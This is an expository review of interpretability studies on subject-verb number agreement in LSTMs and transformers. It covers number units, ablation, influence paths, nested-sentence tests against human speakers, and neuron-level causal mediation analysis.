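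In transformers, the choice between zero and mean ablation often makes little difference to the overall conclusions. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with both, on tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions. For sets of neurons, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98. They also measured how necessary the sets were, compared with removing random neurons. Average necessity was 0.49 under both methods for one way of selecting neurons, and 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation for the other.

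But those sets contained hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the quirks of individual neurons could average out. That can't happen when the experiment removes a single unit for which zero already represents one of the two answers. The size of the LSTM losses, and the fact that they appear for only one grammatical number, may both depend on the choice of zero. The finding that the two units matter doesn't depend on it, because the gradients identify them without setting anything to zero.

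### Keeping and removing the path

Gradients describe small changes, and Lu and colleagues also tested whether the primary path matters when larger parts of the network are held constant. In their compression test, they let the candidates of both layers vary at the subject and fixed all other candidates and gates at their average values. This keeps the subject's primary path and removes the alternatives. They also did the reverse, fixing only the subject's candidates, and repeated both tests for the intervening noun.

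The table gives accuracy in per cent for the NounPP sentences, with the averages for NounPPAdv in the last row.

| Condition | Full model | Only subject's path | Without subject's path | Only intervening noun's path | Without intervening noun's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 95 | 71 | 77 | 77 | 95 |
| SP | 74 | 75 | 36 | 40 | 94 |
| PS | 80 | 69 | 24 | 18 | 92 |
| PP | 97 | 68 | 66 | 58 | 91 |
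| Average | 87 | 70 | 51 | 48 | 93 |
| NounPPAdv average | 96 | 69 | 55 | 50 | 99 |

With only the subject's path, the model gets 70% of NounPP sentences right. Guessing would give 50% and the full model gets 87%, so the path recovers (70 − 50) / (87 − 50), or about 54%, of the accuracy above chance. With the extra adverb, it recovers about 41%. Lu and colleagues say that the primary paths account for most of the model's handling of subject number, which is a generous reading because the first figure is only slightly above half and the second is below it.

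The evidence for the path is stronger when the conditions are considered separately. On sentences with attractors, the path alone averages 72% accuracy and the full model 77%, so the path recovers about 81% of the full model's accuracy above chance. Most of the shortfall is in SS and PP, where the full model benefits from a second noun that happens to match the subject in number, a cue that has nothing to do with grammar.

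When the subject's path is removed, the model still does well if both nouns have the same number, but its accuracy falls to 36% and 24% in the two conditions where they differ, so it is following the intervening noun. Average accuracy drops to 51%, about the same as guessing, because the four conditions are balanced and the model's successes and failures average out.

Removing the path from the intervening noun (the attractor) instead raises accuracy to 93%, above that of the full model. The attractor's number takes the same kind of path to the verb as the subject's does, but favours the wrong form. Suppose the subject adds 2.0 to *q*, the attractor adds −1.5 and everything else adds −0.7. The total is −0.2, so the model chooses the wrong verb form. Fixing the attractor's candidates at their average removes most of the −1.5, which makes the total positive.

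The changes in accuracy fit this explanation. Accuracy rises by 6.5 points on average. SP gains 20 points and PS gains 12, while SS stays the same and PP loses 6, presumably because the model no longer gets help from a plural noun before the verb. The compression test is also the best evidence that attractors leave the subject's signal intact, since enough of that signal survives to give the right verb in over 90% of cases once the competing signal is gone. Lu and colleagues point out that the primary path's share is the same with and without an attractor, but it would also stay the same if the attractor weakened all of the subject's paths equally.

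Some of that competition may take place inside the number units. In SP sentences, the attractor's influence was more negative through unit 776 than through a random other unit in about 94% of comparisons. The same was true of unit 988 in about 85%. The recordings showed these units' input gates nearly shut at the attractor, but the attractor still seems to affect the verb through them. Because the comparison gives only ranks, the effect could be small in absolute terms.

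The test has limits. If Lu and colleagues averaged each gate separately at every word, as their definitions imply, the fixed gates still open and shut at the usual places. The compressed model then doesn't have to compute the timing, so the result doesn't show that the path could work without the rest of the network. But fixing the gates also removes any information they carry about grammatical number. The input gate of unit 988 normally opens only for singular subjects, and an averaged gate would let in part of the candidate for both singular and plural subjects.

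The full model's average is also lower, at 87%, while Lakretz and colleagues' scores for the same four conditions average 94%, so the accuracies in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

The compression test keeps or removes all 650 candidates in each layer at once. It confirms that the subject's number enters through the candidates at the subject, as the concentrated gradients indicated, but it cannot isolate the role of the two units inside the path, so the causal evidence for those still comes from ablation. A closer test would let only cells 776 and 988 vary and hold the other 648 at their averages.

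Yao and colleagues follow the same order in their 2026 work on transformers, using gradients only to propose neurons and then intervening on them to test whether they matter.

### The default number

Influence paths explain the difference between *q* for the real noun and *q* for the neutral one, so they leave out any preference the model has after the neutral noun, which is also part of its decision.

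Suppose the singular verb leads by 1 with the neutral noun, and the right verb leads by 2 with both *boy* and *boys*. The paths from *boy* then account for a change of 2 − 1 = 1. The plural verb trails by 1 with the neutral noun, so the paths from *boys* account for a change of 2 − (−1) = 3. The model would be equally accurate with both nouns, but would depend much more on number when the subject is plural.

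Lu and colleagues mention a default signal when they discuss the smaller shares for plural subjects. They suggest that plural verb forms are more frequent in English, so the model needs less concentrated evidence for them. But Jumelet and colleagues found in 2019 that the constants inside this model's LSTM layers favour the singular, and only those in the output layer favour the plural.

At every word, contextual decomposition splits each cell state and output into an inside part, which comes from the chosen source, and an outside part, which is the rest. Both parts then go through the next update.

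The gates make this difficult, because the cell multiplies its content by a gate that depends on other words. Jumelet and colleagues assign the product to the subject if the subject supplied the content and a later word opened the gate, but not if the subject affected only the gate and another word supplied the content. Under this rule, the subject's number can persist until the verb even though later words determine how long the cell keeps it.

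The sigmoid and tanh functions raise another problem, because applying them to a sum does not give the sum of their separate results. Suppose the subject adds 1 and a constant adds 2 to the input of a tanh, so the output is tanh(3) = 0.995. If the constant is added first, it accounts for tanh(2) = 0.964 and the subject for only the remaining 0.031. If the subject is added first, it accounts for tanh(1) = 0.762 and the constant for 0.233. Averaging over both orders gives the subject 0.396 and the constant 0.599. These averages are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors.

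An earlier version of the method always put the constants first, which inflated their share, so its figures differ from those of the later version.

With only the subject's contribution kept, the model chose the right verb in every simple sentence with a plural subject, but in only 73.3% of those with a singular one. The output layer's preference for plurals explains some of the difference, and removing that layer's constants raises the singular figure to 91.3%. The constants inside the LSTM layers alone gave the right verb in all the singular sentences, and in 97.3% of them when the output layer's constants were included. The singular verb in *the boy greets* therefore depends partly on a preference the model has before it reads *boy*.

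The results for NounPP sentences match those of the compression test. The intervening noun harms agreement when its number differs from the subject's and can help when it is the same. Keeping only the subject's part raises accuracy from 87.2% to 90.3% in SP and from 92.0% to 100% in PS, because it leaves out the attractor. In SS it lowers accuracy from 99.2% to 93.0%.

Jumelet and colleagues describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, but contextual decomposition only divides up the activity of a normal run, without changing that activity to see how the result differs. A more direct test would replace *boy* with Lu and colleagues' neutral noun, the halfway vector, and compare the model's scores for the two verb forms. This would show which number the model favours without evidence about the subject's number, including any effect of the output layer. Averaging over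 many nouns and verbs would reduce the influence of individual words.

The same model also uses default reasoning for pronouns. The output layer's constants are 7.75 for *he* and 6.09 for *she*, which alone would make *he* about five times as probable as *she*. The model can overcome this preference when the evidence is clear: in sentences about two people with unambiguously female descriptions, such as *bride*, it preferred *he* in only 1.2% of cases. When the descriptions were stereotypically female jobs, such as *nurse*, it preferred *he* in 84.6% of cases. It also preferred *he* for stereotypically male jobs, so the model requires explicit evidence for *she* but not for *he*.

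Yao and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for number in pythia-1b. The subject neurons in the model's agreement circuit respond strongly to plural nouns but respond to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that are not nouns.

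## Testing the account on nested sentences, in models and in people

A cell that stores a single value can't store the grammatical number of two subjects at once. It rarely has to, because in most sentences the first subject's verb comes before the next subject. But in *the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids*, the model still needs the number of *son* when it reaches *girl*, and it must then carry the number of *girl* past *fathers* to *loves*. Lakretz and colleagues reasoned that if only a few units can carry number past another noun, an LSTM should fail on sentences like this one.

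They also predicted where the network would fail. If the input gate of a long-range number unit closes after the first subject, as it does in simpler sentences, the unit stores the number of *son* but not of *girl*. The network should then get the outer verb, *avoids*, right and the inner verb, *loves*, wrong. If its memory simply faded with distance, the outer verb would be harder, because eight words separate *son* from *avoids* and only four separate *girl* from *loves*.

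The English model has two long-range units, but this doesn't obviously let it track the numbers of both subjects in a nested sentence. With a plural outer subject and a singular inner one, unit 776 could in principle hold one number while unit 988 held the other. But nothing in either unit marks which verb its number is for, so the output layer would receive both signals at both verbs unless the units' output gates opened at different times. The weights between the units also make this arrangement unlikely, because they tend to keep one unit empty while the other is full.

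### Successive and nested dependencies

Lakretz and colleagues tested the prediction on four types of Italian sentence, each with two subject-verb pairs. They chose Italian partly because the published Italian model performs better on nested sentences than the English one. In successive sentences, the outer subject's verb comes before the inner subject. In nested sentences, the inner subject and verb come between the outer subject and its verb. Both kinds have a short version, with the inner subject next to its verb, and a long version, with a prepositional phrase between them.

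| Type | Italian example | English gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | Il figlio dice che il ragazzo ama | The son says that the boy loves |
| Long-Successive | Il figlio dice che l'amico accanto al ragazzo conosce | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows |
| Short-Nested | Il figlio che il ragazzo osserva evita | The son that the boy observes avoids |
| Long-Nested | Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

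The successive sentences serve as controls. A long successive sentence has as many nouns and verbs as a long nested one, but the model never has to store two grammatical numbers at once.

For each type, the researchers generated 4,096 sentences from a small vocabulary that included 20 nouns and 16 ordinary verbs. Each noun could be singular (S) or plural (P), so the long sentences have three-letter labels for the outer subject, the inner subject and the noun in the prepositional phrase. *The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid* is a PSP sentence.

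### The number unit during the inner clause

Unit 815, the top number unit in the published Italian model, behaved as predicted. In successive sentences, it reset after the first verb and then kept the second subject's number, even past an attractor. In nested sentences, it kept the outer subject's number until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number.

The recordings show that unit 815 both stores the outer subject's number and sends it to the output layer while the model chooses the inner verb. If the two subjects differ in number, this output makes the wrong form of the inner verb more likely, and accuracy could fall below chance. If the unit's output gate were shut, the stored number would have no effect on that choice.

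The recordings give no sign that another unit stored the inner subject's number, although ablation had shown that the Italian model relies on more than one unit for plural subjects. In long nested sentences, the second-ranked unit also tracked the outer subject's number, though less reliably, and the third showed no clear long-range storage. The model seems to keep a weaker second copy of the outer subject's number and to have no separate place for the inner subject's.

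### The model's errors

The table compares the predictions with the model's results for sentences in which the two subjects differ in number. The researchers tested only the inner verb of successive sentences, because they expected it to be the harder one.

| Type | Verb | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | Inner | Good | Almost no errors |
| Long-Successive | Inner | Good | Almost no errors |
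| Short-Nested | Outer | Good | Better than chance |
| Short-Nested | Inner | None | Many errors, but better than chance |
| Long-Nested | Outer | Good | Better than chance |
| Long-Nested | Inner | Poor | Worse than chance |

The model made more errors on the outer verbs of nested sentences than on successive sentences, so its performance on those verbs was good only in relative terms. The account succeeds most clearly on the inner verb of long nested sentences, where the model chose the form that matched the outer subject in most cases. Lakretz and colleagues report the same effects across all 20 Italian models, so the effects don't depend on one set of starting weights.

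Copying the number of the latest noun would not produce this result, and neither would following the majority of the nouns. When the two subjects differ in number, the noun in the prepositional phrase either differs from the inner subject too (PSP and SPS) or matches it (PSS and SPP). Both rules would choose the wrong inner verb in PSP and SPS and the right one in PSS and SPP, so either would score 50% if the conditions were equally common. The model did worse than that, so the outer subject must have an influence of its own.

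The short nested sentences are harder to explain than they seem. Lakretz and colleagues made no prediction for their inner verbs because the short-range units might compensate. In *il figlio che il ragazzo osserva evita*, the short-range units hold the number of *ragazzo* just before *osserva*, and the researchers credit these units with keeping accuracy above chance. But in *il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce* ("the boy next to the woman knows"), the short-range units hold the number of *donna* just before the verb, yet the long-range units usually prevail.

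Suppose, using invented values, that the long-range units add 1.0 to the score of the verb form that matches the grammatical number they hold, and the short-range units add 0.6 for theirs. In the sentence about the boy and the woman, the correct verb scores 0.4 higher than the incorrect one even if *donna* becomes plural. In the nested sentence, the long-range units hold the number of *figlio*, so with plural *ragazzi* the correct inner verb would score 0.4 lower than the incorrect one. No fixed pair of strengths gives the correct verb in both cases.

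The balance between the long-range and short-range units must therefore change. The output gates of the long-range units might open less inside a relative clause, or the short-range units might respond more strongly to a noun after *che* than to one after a preposition. Either would mean that some information about structure affects how much influence each set of units has. Comparing the outputs of both sets just before *osserva* and just before *conosce* would show which set changes.

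### Too little memory or too little practice?

The model might also fail on long nested sentences because it has rarely seen any. Lakretz and colleagues answer that people rarely encounter such sentences either. They add that the model's training text contains about 80 million words, while children hear fewer than 30 million in their first three years. The comparison with children is less relevant because the people they tested were adults with an average age of 23. At ten million words a year, these adults would have encountered about 230 million words, more than the training text contains.

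Artificial languages allow a better test, because researchers can control how much nesting the training sentences contain. In a 2021 study, Lakretz and colleagues trained six types of recurrent network on one such language. All of them handled dependencies longer than those in training, but none handled deeper nesting systematically, including those with a built-in stack, a form of memory designed for nested structures. Even after training on sentences with up to five levels of nesting, the networks failed on deeper ones.

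Lack of any experience with nesting therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the results also suggest, and the researchers conclude, that such models develop a capacity limit that reflects their training text. The inability to hold two numbers may be a property of the solution the Italian models learned rather than of LSTMs in general.

### Italian speakers on the same sentences

To find out whether people have a similar limit, Lakretz and colleagues tested 61 native Italian speakers, all psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each student checked 540 sentences of the same four types for violations. Some sentences contained a verb with the wrong number. Others contained unrelated mistakes, such as an infinitive in place of a conjugated verb or a pencil that says something, so that checking only for number would not be enough. An error meant that a student had missed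 a verb with the wrong number.

Like the model, the students made few errors on successive sentences. They made more on nested sentences when the two subjects differed in number. This mismatch increased errors more at the inner verb than at the outer one, in both the short (p = 0.02) and long (p = 0.008) versions. The result confirmed the more surprising half of the prediction, since the outer subject is always farther from its verb.

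The model's performance collapsed on long nested sentences, but the students stayed above chance on the inner verb, although only just (p = 0.028). The researchers had also predicted that a mismatch between the subjects would be more harmful when the inner dependency was longer, and the model clearly showed this effect. The students made more errors on the inner verb when the dependency was long, but the mismatch did not do significantly more harm. An experiment with 61 people can miss an effect that shows up easily in thousands of model predictions, so this isn't strong evidence that people lack it.

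The two tests also measure different things. The model chose between a singular and a plural verb, so chance is 50%. The students reported violations, so whether they score above or below chance depends partly on how willing they are to report one. A student who reported a violation in 40% of all sentences, whether or not they were correct, would miss 60% of wrong verbs without being misled by any noun. Combining missed violations with false alarms on correct sentences would make the comparison fairer.

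Lakretz and colleagues consider the possibility that people and networks differ only in degree. People can follow some sentences with two long dependencies open at once, but find three levels of nesting nearly impossible. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) gives the example *The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away*. If the model has room for one number and people have room for two, people should fail on three long dependencies in the way the model fails on two. The experiment used no more than two, so it did not test this prediction.

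A theory without a sparse memory can also explain why the inner verb is harder. In this theory, people retrieve earlier words from memory when they reach a verb, and can retrieve the wrong one if it shares features with the right one. Simulations based on it predict longer processing times at the inner verb than at the outer one, partly because people must also retrieve the relative pronoun at the inner verb. Lakretz and colleagues note that this fits their results, though processing times do not translate directly into error rates.

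An older theory, that an attractor's number can spread up the syntactic tree and interfere with the subject, fits less well. In nested sentences, the interfering noun is the outer subject, which is higher in the tree than the inner verb, so its number would have to spread down.

### Transformers fail on the same verb

If sparse storage causes the failure, a network that stores number differently might avoid it. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) gave the nested tasks to eight transformers and to the English LSTM that contains units 776 and 988. Four of the transformers were GPT-2 models of different sizes, which predict the next word from the words before it. Two were RoBERTa models of different sizes, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The other two were Italian models.

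The GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb of short nested sentences such as *the keys that the man holds are*. On the outer verb, their error rates stayed at or below 20%, and the largest model was close to perfect on both verbs. Adding *near the cabinet* after *the man* pushed all four GPT-2 models below chance on the inner verb in the PSP condition, in which a singular inner subject stands between two plural nouns. Both RoBERTa models and the English LSTM fell below chance in PSP and in the reverse condition, SPS. On the longer outer dependency, GPT-2 and the LSTM stayed above chance.

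The Italian transformers are less informative. They scored below chance even on the outer verb of short nested sentences, which the Italian LSTM got right more often than not. Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the transformers had too little training.

The researchers stress that adding only three words turned near-perfect performance into worse than guessing. But one of those words is a noun, and in PSP and SPS it matches the outer subject in number rather than the inner one. The first noun, the latest noun and most of the nouns therefore match the wrong verb form. Sentences in which the added phrase contains no noun, such as *the keys that the man quite often holds*, would show how much of the drop comes from distance alone.

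GPT-2's results also differ from those of a memory with room for one number. Such a memory should fail in SPS as well as PSP, because in both it would hold the wrong number for the inner verb. GPT-2 stayed above chance in SPS, but a preference for plural verbs could have kept it there, since all the English models that predict words in order made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones. The Italian LSTM had the opposite bias. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that both networks do worse with the grammatically marked verb form, which is singular in English (*holds*) and plural in Italian.

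A transformer also has no cell that an earlier subject could occupy. When GPT-2 predicts the verb after *the keys that the man near the cabinet*, its attention heads can still take information from both *keys* and *man*. The failure is therefore more likely to come from choosing the wrong noun, or weighting the nouns incorrectly, than from a lack of storage.

Transformers also score below chance on the inner verb, which weakens the case for inferring sparse storage from the LSTM's errors. An LSTM would be expected to make these errors if its few number units already held another subject's number, but that explanation doesn't apply to transformers. Both kinds of model may fail because sentences with two long nested dependencies are rare in the training text. Lakretz and colleagues leave open whether transformers learn a strategy similar to the LSTM's.

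On short nested sentences, the English LSTM made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with error rates above 20% in all four conditions. In the SS and PP conditions, both nouns have the same number, so a conflict between them can't explain the errors there. The network may have misjudged where the relative clause ended, as the LSTMs that Linzen and Leonard studied in 2018 seemed to do. Whatever the cause, the network can choose the wrong verb form even when a unit holds the correct number.

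### Giving the models examples

The comparison also favoured people, because the students received instructions for their task while the transformers received only the beginnings of sentences. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, describes how Lampinen (2024) tried to correct this in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* Lampinen put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence, and tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

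With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people and outperformed them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model outperformed people on almost all the nested structures. Both models improved significantly with eight examples. Lampinen points out that two examples convey less information than the instructions people received. According to Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), people may also need practice to manage the hardest cases.

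Examples in the prompt don't change a model's weights, so if they allow a model to choose the right inner verb, the number of the inner subject must have been available to it. Poor performance without examples then reflects how the model uses that information. This supports the view that transformers have trouble selecting the right number rather than storing it. It's only indirect evidence about GPT-2, though, because GPT-2 is much smaller than Chinchilla and Lampinen's results, as Lappin describes them, don't cover it.

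The same test would be useful for the LSTM. Example sentences could change the network's cell states at the start of a new sentence, but they would not give it another unit that can carry a number past a noun. If the capacity account is right, examples should improve accuracy on the inner verb of long nested sentences only slightly. A large improvement would suggest that the LSTM, too, had the information but did not use it.

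Researchers still draw different conclusions from the transformer results. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* cites Lampinen's paper as evidence that even large models such as Chinchilla often fail on harder grammatical tasks. This is compatible with Lappin's account if the models fail mainly when given no examples. Lappin also reports Oh and Linzen's (2025) argument that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to large amounts of earlier text. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) examines when models switch from using structure to using shortcuts, and *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) also studies difficult sentences.

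### How far the recordings identify the cause

The explanation for the Italian LSTM's errors rests on the model's internal activity as well as the errors themselves. Lakretz and colleagues made their prediction from how number units behaved in simpler sentences, then recorded the top unit in the nested ones. When the model chose the inner verb, the unit still held the outer subject's number, and its output weights favour verbs of that number. This explains why the model errs on the verb whose subject is nearer, and why it does worse than guessing. GPT-2's errors have no comparable explanation, because the 2022 study did not examine the models' internal activity.

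The researchers ablated units in sentences with one dependency but left them intact in their reported tests on nested sentences. Setting unit 815 to zero just before the inner verb would help show whether it causes the errors. In PSS sentences, the short-range units hold the singular number of the latest noun, which matches the inner subject. Removing unit 815's competing plural signal should therefore make the model choose the right verb more often. In PSP sentences, the same ablation should help much less, because the short-range units also hold a plural.

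The 20 Italian models allow another test without new training, because they differ in how much agreement worsens when the best number unit is removed. If sparse storage causes the failure, the models that depend most on a single unit should also make the most errors on the inner verb of long nested sentences.

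## Intervening on single neurons in transformers

Finlayson and colleagues had already examined GPT-2's internal activity on simpler agreement sentences in 2021. They took the sentence templates from the LSTM ablation study, enlarged the vocabulary and added relative clauses. They swapped activations rather than switching neurons off, giving one neuron at a time the value it takes when the subject has the opposite grammatical number.

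### The indirect effect of one neuron

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, developed the method to study gender bias in language models. They changed *the nurse said that* to *the man said that*, and looked for the neurons that passed the change on to the choice between *he* and *she*. Finlayson and colleagues changed the subject's number instead. For each sentence beginning, they calculated the ratio

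$$y = \frac{p(\text{wrong verb form})}{p(\text{right verb form})}$$

where "right" and "wrong" always refer to the original subject. The indirect effect of a neuron is the relative change in this ratio when that neuron alone receives the swap:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y_{\text{swapped}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1$$

They averaged this over many sentences and verbs. A neuron that has no effect scores 0, and one that carries the subject's number to the verb scores above 0, because the swap makes the wrong verb form more likely.

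Suppose, with invented numbers, that after *the mother behind the cars* a model gives *approves* a probability of 2% and *approve* 0.1%, so *y*, the ratio of the second to the first, is 0.05. Setting one neuron to the value it has for *the mothers behind the cars* changes the probabilities to 1.6% and 0.16%. This raises *y* to 0.10, so the neuron's indirect effect is 0.10 / 0.05 − 1 = 1. Changing the subject itself might reverse the original probabilities to 0.1% and 2%, which makes *y* 20 and the total effect 20 / 0.05 − 1 = 399.

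Indirect effects are useful for ranking neurons, but they are a poor guide to how much of the total change a neuron accounts for, because they are not additive. This neuron's indirect effect is small compared with the total effect of 399, yet the swap doubled the ratio, and the full change of subject multiplied it by 400. If other neurons also doubled the ratio and their effects multiplied, about nine of them would account for the whole change.

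The total effects were large. When the verb directly followed its subject, they ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000 across GPT-2 sizes, compared with less than 250 for gender bias. They did not consistently increase with model size. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming, while intervening phrases with a noun reduced them. In every structure, GPT-2 preferred the correct form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural may be GPT-2's default and cite Jumelet and colleagues for a similar default in LSTMs, but in the LSTM that Jumelet's team studied, only the output layer favoured the plural.

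### Two patterns across the layers

The study used 300 sentence beginnings for each of six structures. It covered five sizes of GPT-2, from 6 to 48 layers, and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. The table shows where in GPT-2 the neurons had their largest indirect effects.

| Structure | Example | Where effects are largest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the athlete confuses | Last layers |
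| Within a relative clause | the friend that the lawyers like | Last layers |
| Across one adverb | the kids gently admire | Layer 0 and upper-middle layers |
| Across two adverbs | the father openly and deliberately avoids | Layer 0 and upper-middle layers |
| Across a prepositional phrase | the mother behind the cars approves | Layer 0 and upper-middle layers |
| Across a relative clause | the farmer that the parents love confuses | Layer 0 and upper-middle layers |

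A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector, not one of the neurons inside an MLP. Layer 0 is the vector for the word before any processing. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 1,024 coordinates each, so with layer 0 there are 25,600 neurons to test.

When subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the last layers. With even one word between them, the effects instead peaked twice and then fell to zero at the top of the network. Transformer-XL behaved the same way. In a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were tiny and stayed near zero above layer 0, so the patterns result from training and not from the architecture alone.

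Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 may have two agreement mechanisms, one for adjacent verbs and one for all others. The position of their swaps could explain at least part of the difference more simply. Vig and colleagues made their swaps at the position of the word they had changed. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they swapped neurons at the subject's position. In *the athlete confuses*, GPT-2 also predicts the verb from that position, so the last layer there directly affects the choice of verb. In *the kids gently admire*, GPT-2 predicts the verb from the position of *gently*, and attention heads have to move the number there from *kids*. No head can do so after the last layer, so a swap at *kids* in that layer cannot affect the verb, even if the model represents number in the same way in both sentences.

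XLNet showed only one pattern: the effects approached zero in the last layer for every structure. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this to its training on sentences in many word orders, which might discourage a special mechanism for adjacent words. Where the model makes its prediction could also explain it, because XLNet was designed to predict a word from a separate set of vectors rather than from the previous word's position. But position can't be the whole explanation for other models, because later work also found two patterns in BERT, which likewise predicts a missing verb at the verb's own position.

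### How far the comparison with the LSTM goes

Finlayson and colleagues describe their two patterns as consistent with the LSTM's separate units for long-range and short-range number, but the resemblance is looser than that suggests. A single adverb was enough to change the pattern in GPT-2 but made little difference in the LSTM, where the two kinds of unit differed in whether they kept the subject's number past another noun.

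The LSTM's two kinds of unit are in the same layer and can store opposite grammatical numbers at the same word. The GPT-2 curves, by contrast, show how strong the effects are in each layer, but the same neurons could produce both patterns.

To test whether different syntactic structures relied on the same neurons, Finlayson and colleagues selected the 5% of neurons with the highest indirect effects in each layer and compared these sets between structures. Similar structures shared more neurons. In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium, the overlaps closely matched a measure of syntactic similarity based on features such as the presence of a relative clause. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they displayed the best-fitting layer in each model and had doubled the weight of distance in their similarity measure after an earlier version gave results that seemed less natural to them.

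The choice of a 5% cut also affects the comparison between models. It selects about 38 neurons per layer in the smallest GPT-2 and 80 in the largest. In larger models, the highest effect in each layer was lower and the peaks extended over more layers, so Finlayson and colleagues infer that agreement is spread over more neurons. That is plausible, but a lower average over 80 neurons could also hide a few with strong effects. Their averages over all neurons had the same shape across layers, so the cut did not create the two patterns.

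Swapping neurons one at a time can miss redundant ones, just as removing LSTM units one at a time can. The LSTM study also removed units in groups, but Finlayson and colleagues left testing groups of neurons to later work.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and found no consistent result. Positive and negative effects roughly cancelled out in most structures, and they suspected that the effects were noise. Later studies did find a few heads that carry number. The method of intervention may explain the difference. Vig and colleagues swapped a head's attention weights, which determine the words it attends to, but not the content it moves. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, a head that attends to the subject equally strongly for *boy* and *boys* would have scored zero, however much number information it carried to the verb.

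Setting heads to zero gave a more consistent result. A head in the lowest layer mattered in every structure and always attended to the second word. In these templates, the second word is always the first noun, so the head could be contributing to the first-noun shortcut.

### Agreement neurons in several languages

Mueller, Xia and Linzen extended the method to French, German, Dutch and Finnish in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022). They compared XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word, with BERT models, which predict masked words. The BERT models included a multilingual version and a separate one for each language. The two patterns across layers appeared in every language.

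They then took the 30 neurons with the highest indirect effects for each structure, from any layer, and counted how many each pair of structures shared. Within English, the agreement structures shared many neurons. To test whether these neurons simply respond to words that often occur together, the researchers repeated the search with pairs such as *coaxial cable* and typical descriptions such as *red apple*. Those searches selected almost none of the agreement neurons. However, the overlap fell when the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, so some neurons may respond partly to particular words.

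The overlap between languages depended on the model. In XGLM, it was significant for every pair of structures, and no higher when both languages had the same structure. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only between sentences with a prepositional phrase and other long-distance sentences. Even a small overlap can be significant, because two random sets of 30 from XGLM's 25,600 neurons would share at least one neuron only about 3.5% of the time. Mueller and colleagues therefore conclude that most agreement neurons are specific to one language, even in XGLM.

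### How many neurons does agreement need?

Mueller and colleagues also swapped neurons in groups, which the earlier study had not done. They ranked all neurons by indirect effect and swapped the top group, then added the next group, and so on until they had swapped every neuron. Swapping all of them is equivalent to changing the subject itself, so it produces the total effect. The table gives the results for English sentences in which the subject and verb are adjacent.

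| Model | Neurons | Share needed to reach the total effect | Share at which the effect peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9,984 | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Multilingual BERT | 9,984 | 1.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 25,600 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| XGLM | 25,600 | 4.5% | 16.5% |

For BERT, 1.0% is a single group of 96 neurons, the smallest number the test could detect. For GPT-2, 17.5% is nearly 4,500 neurons. Agreement looks widely distributed here compared with the LSTM, in which removing two units could reduce it to chance, but reaching the total effect is a much stricter requirement because the model's preference must be completely reversed, not just eliminated.

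The effect peaks before all neurons have been swapped because many of the remaining neurons have small negative effects, which push the model back towards the verb form that fits the original subject. In multilingual BERT, these almost cancel the positive effects, so the total effect for adjacent verbs was close to zero, although a selected set of neurons reached an effect of about 340. BERT models need only a small share of their neurons to reach the total effect, but that total is often 100 times smaller than in models like GPT-2, so the small share alone doesn't show that their agreement neurons are unusually powerful. Mueller and colleagues rely more on the position of the peak, which came earlier in most BERT models than in GPT-2 and XGLM. They conclude that agreement neurons are sparser in models that predict masked words.

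In the LSTM, long dependencies relied on one or two units, while many units could handle short ones. XGLM showed the opposite pattern. When a relative clause separated subject and verb, adding almost any group of neurons to the intervention increased its effect, so Mueller and colleagues conclude that most of the network carries long-range number. Adjacent agreement relied on fewer neurons. This contrast is the clearest sign that the LSTM's pattern doesn't carry over to transformers, though it comes from one model. The XGLM result also conflicts with Finlayson and colleagues' suggestion that separation concentrates number in fewer neurons, which they based on lower peaks in the single-neuron tests.

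The neuron count may exaggerate how widely grammatical number is distributed. A transformer's residual stream carries each coordinate from layer to layer, so one stored value can be counted as up to 25 neurons in XGLM, whereas an LSTM cell that holds a value for ten words counts as one unit.

### Units shared by different kinds of agreement

By December 2025, researchers were looking for such units in newer models and for many grammatical rules at once. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, for each of 67 grammatical phenomena.

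For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every coordinate of every layer's output at the last token of each sentence. They then used a *t*-test to select the 1% of these units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which is about 1,300 of 131,000 units in Mistral-7B.

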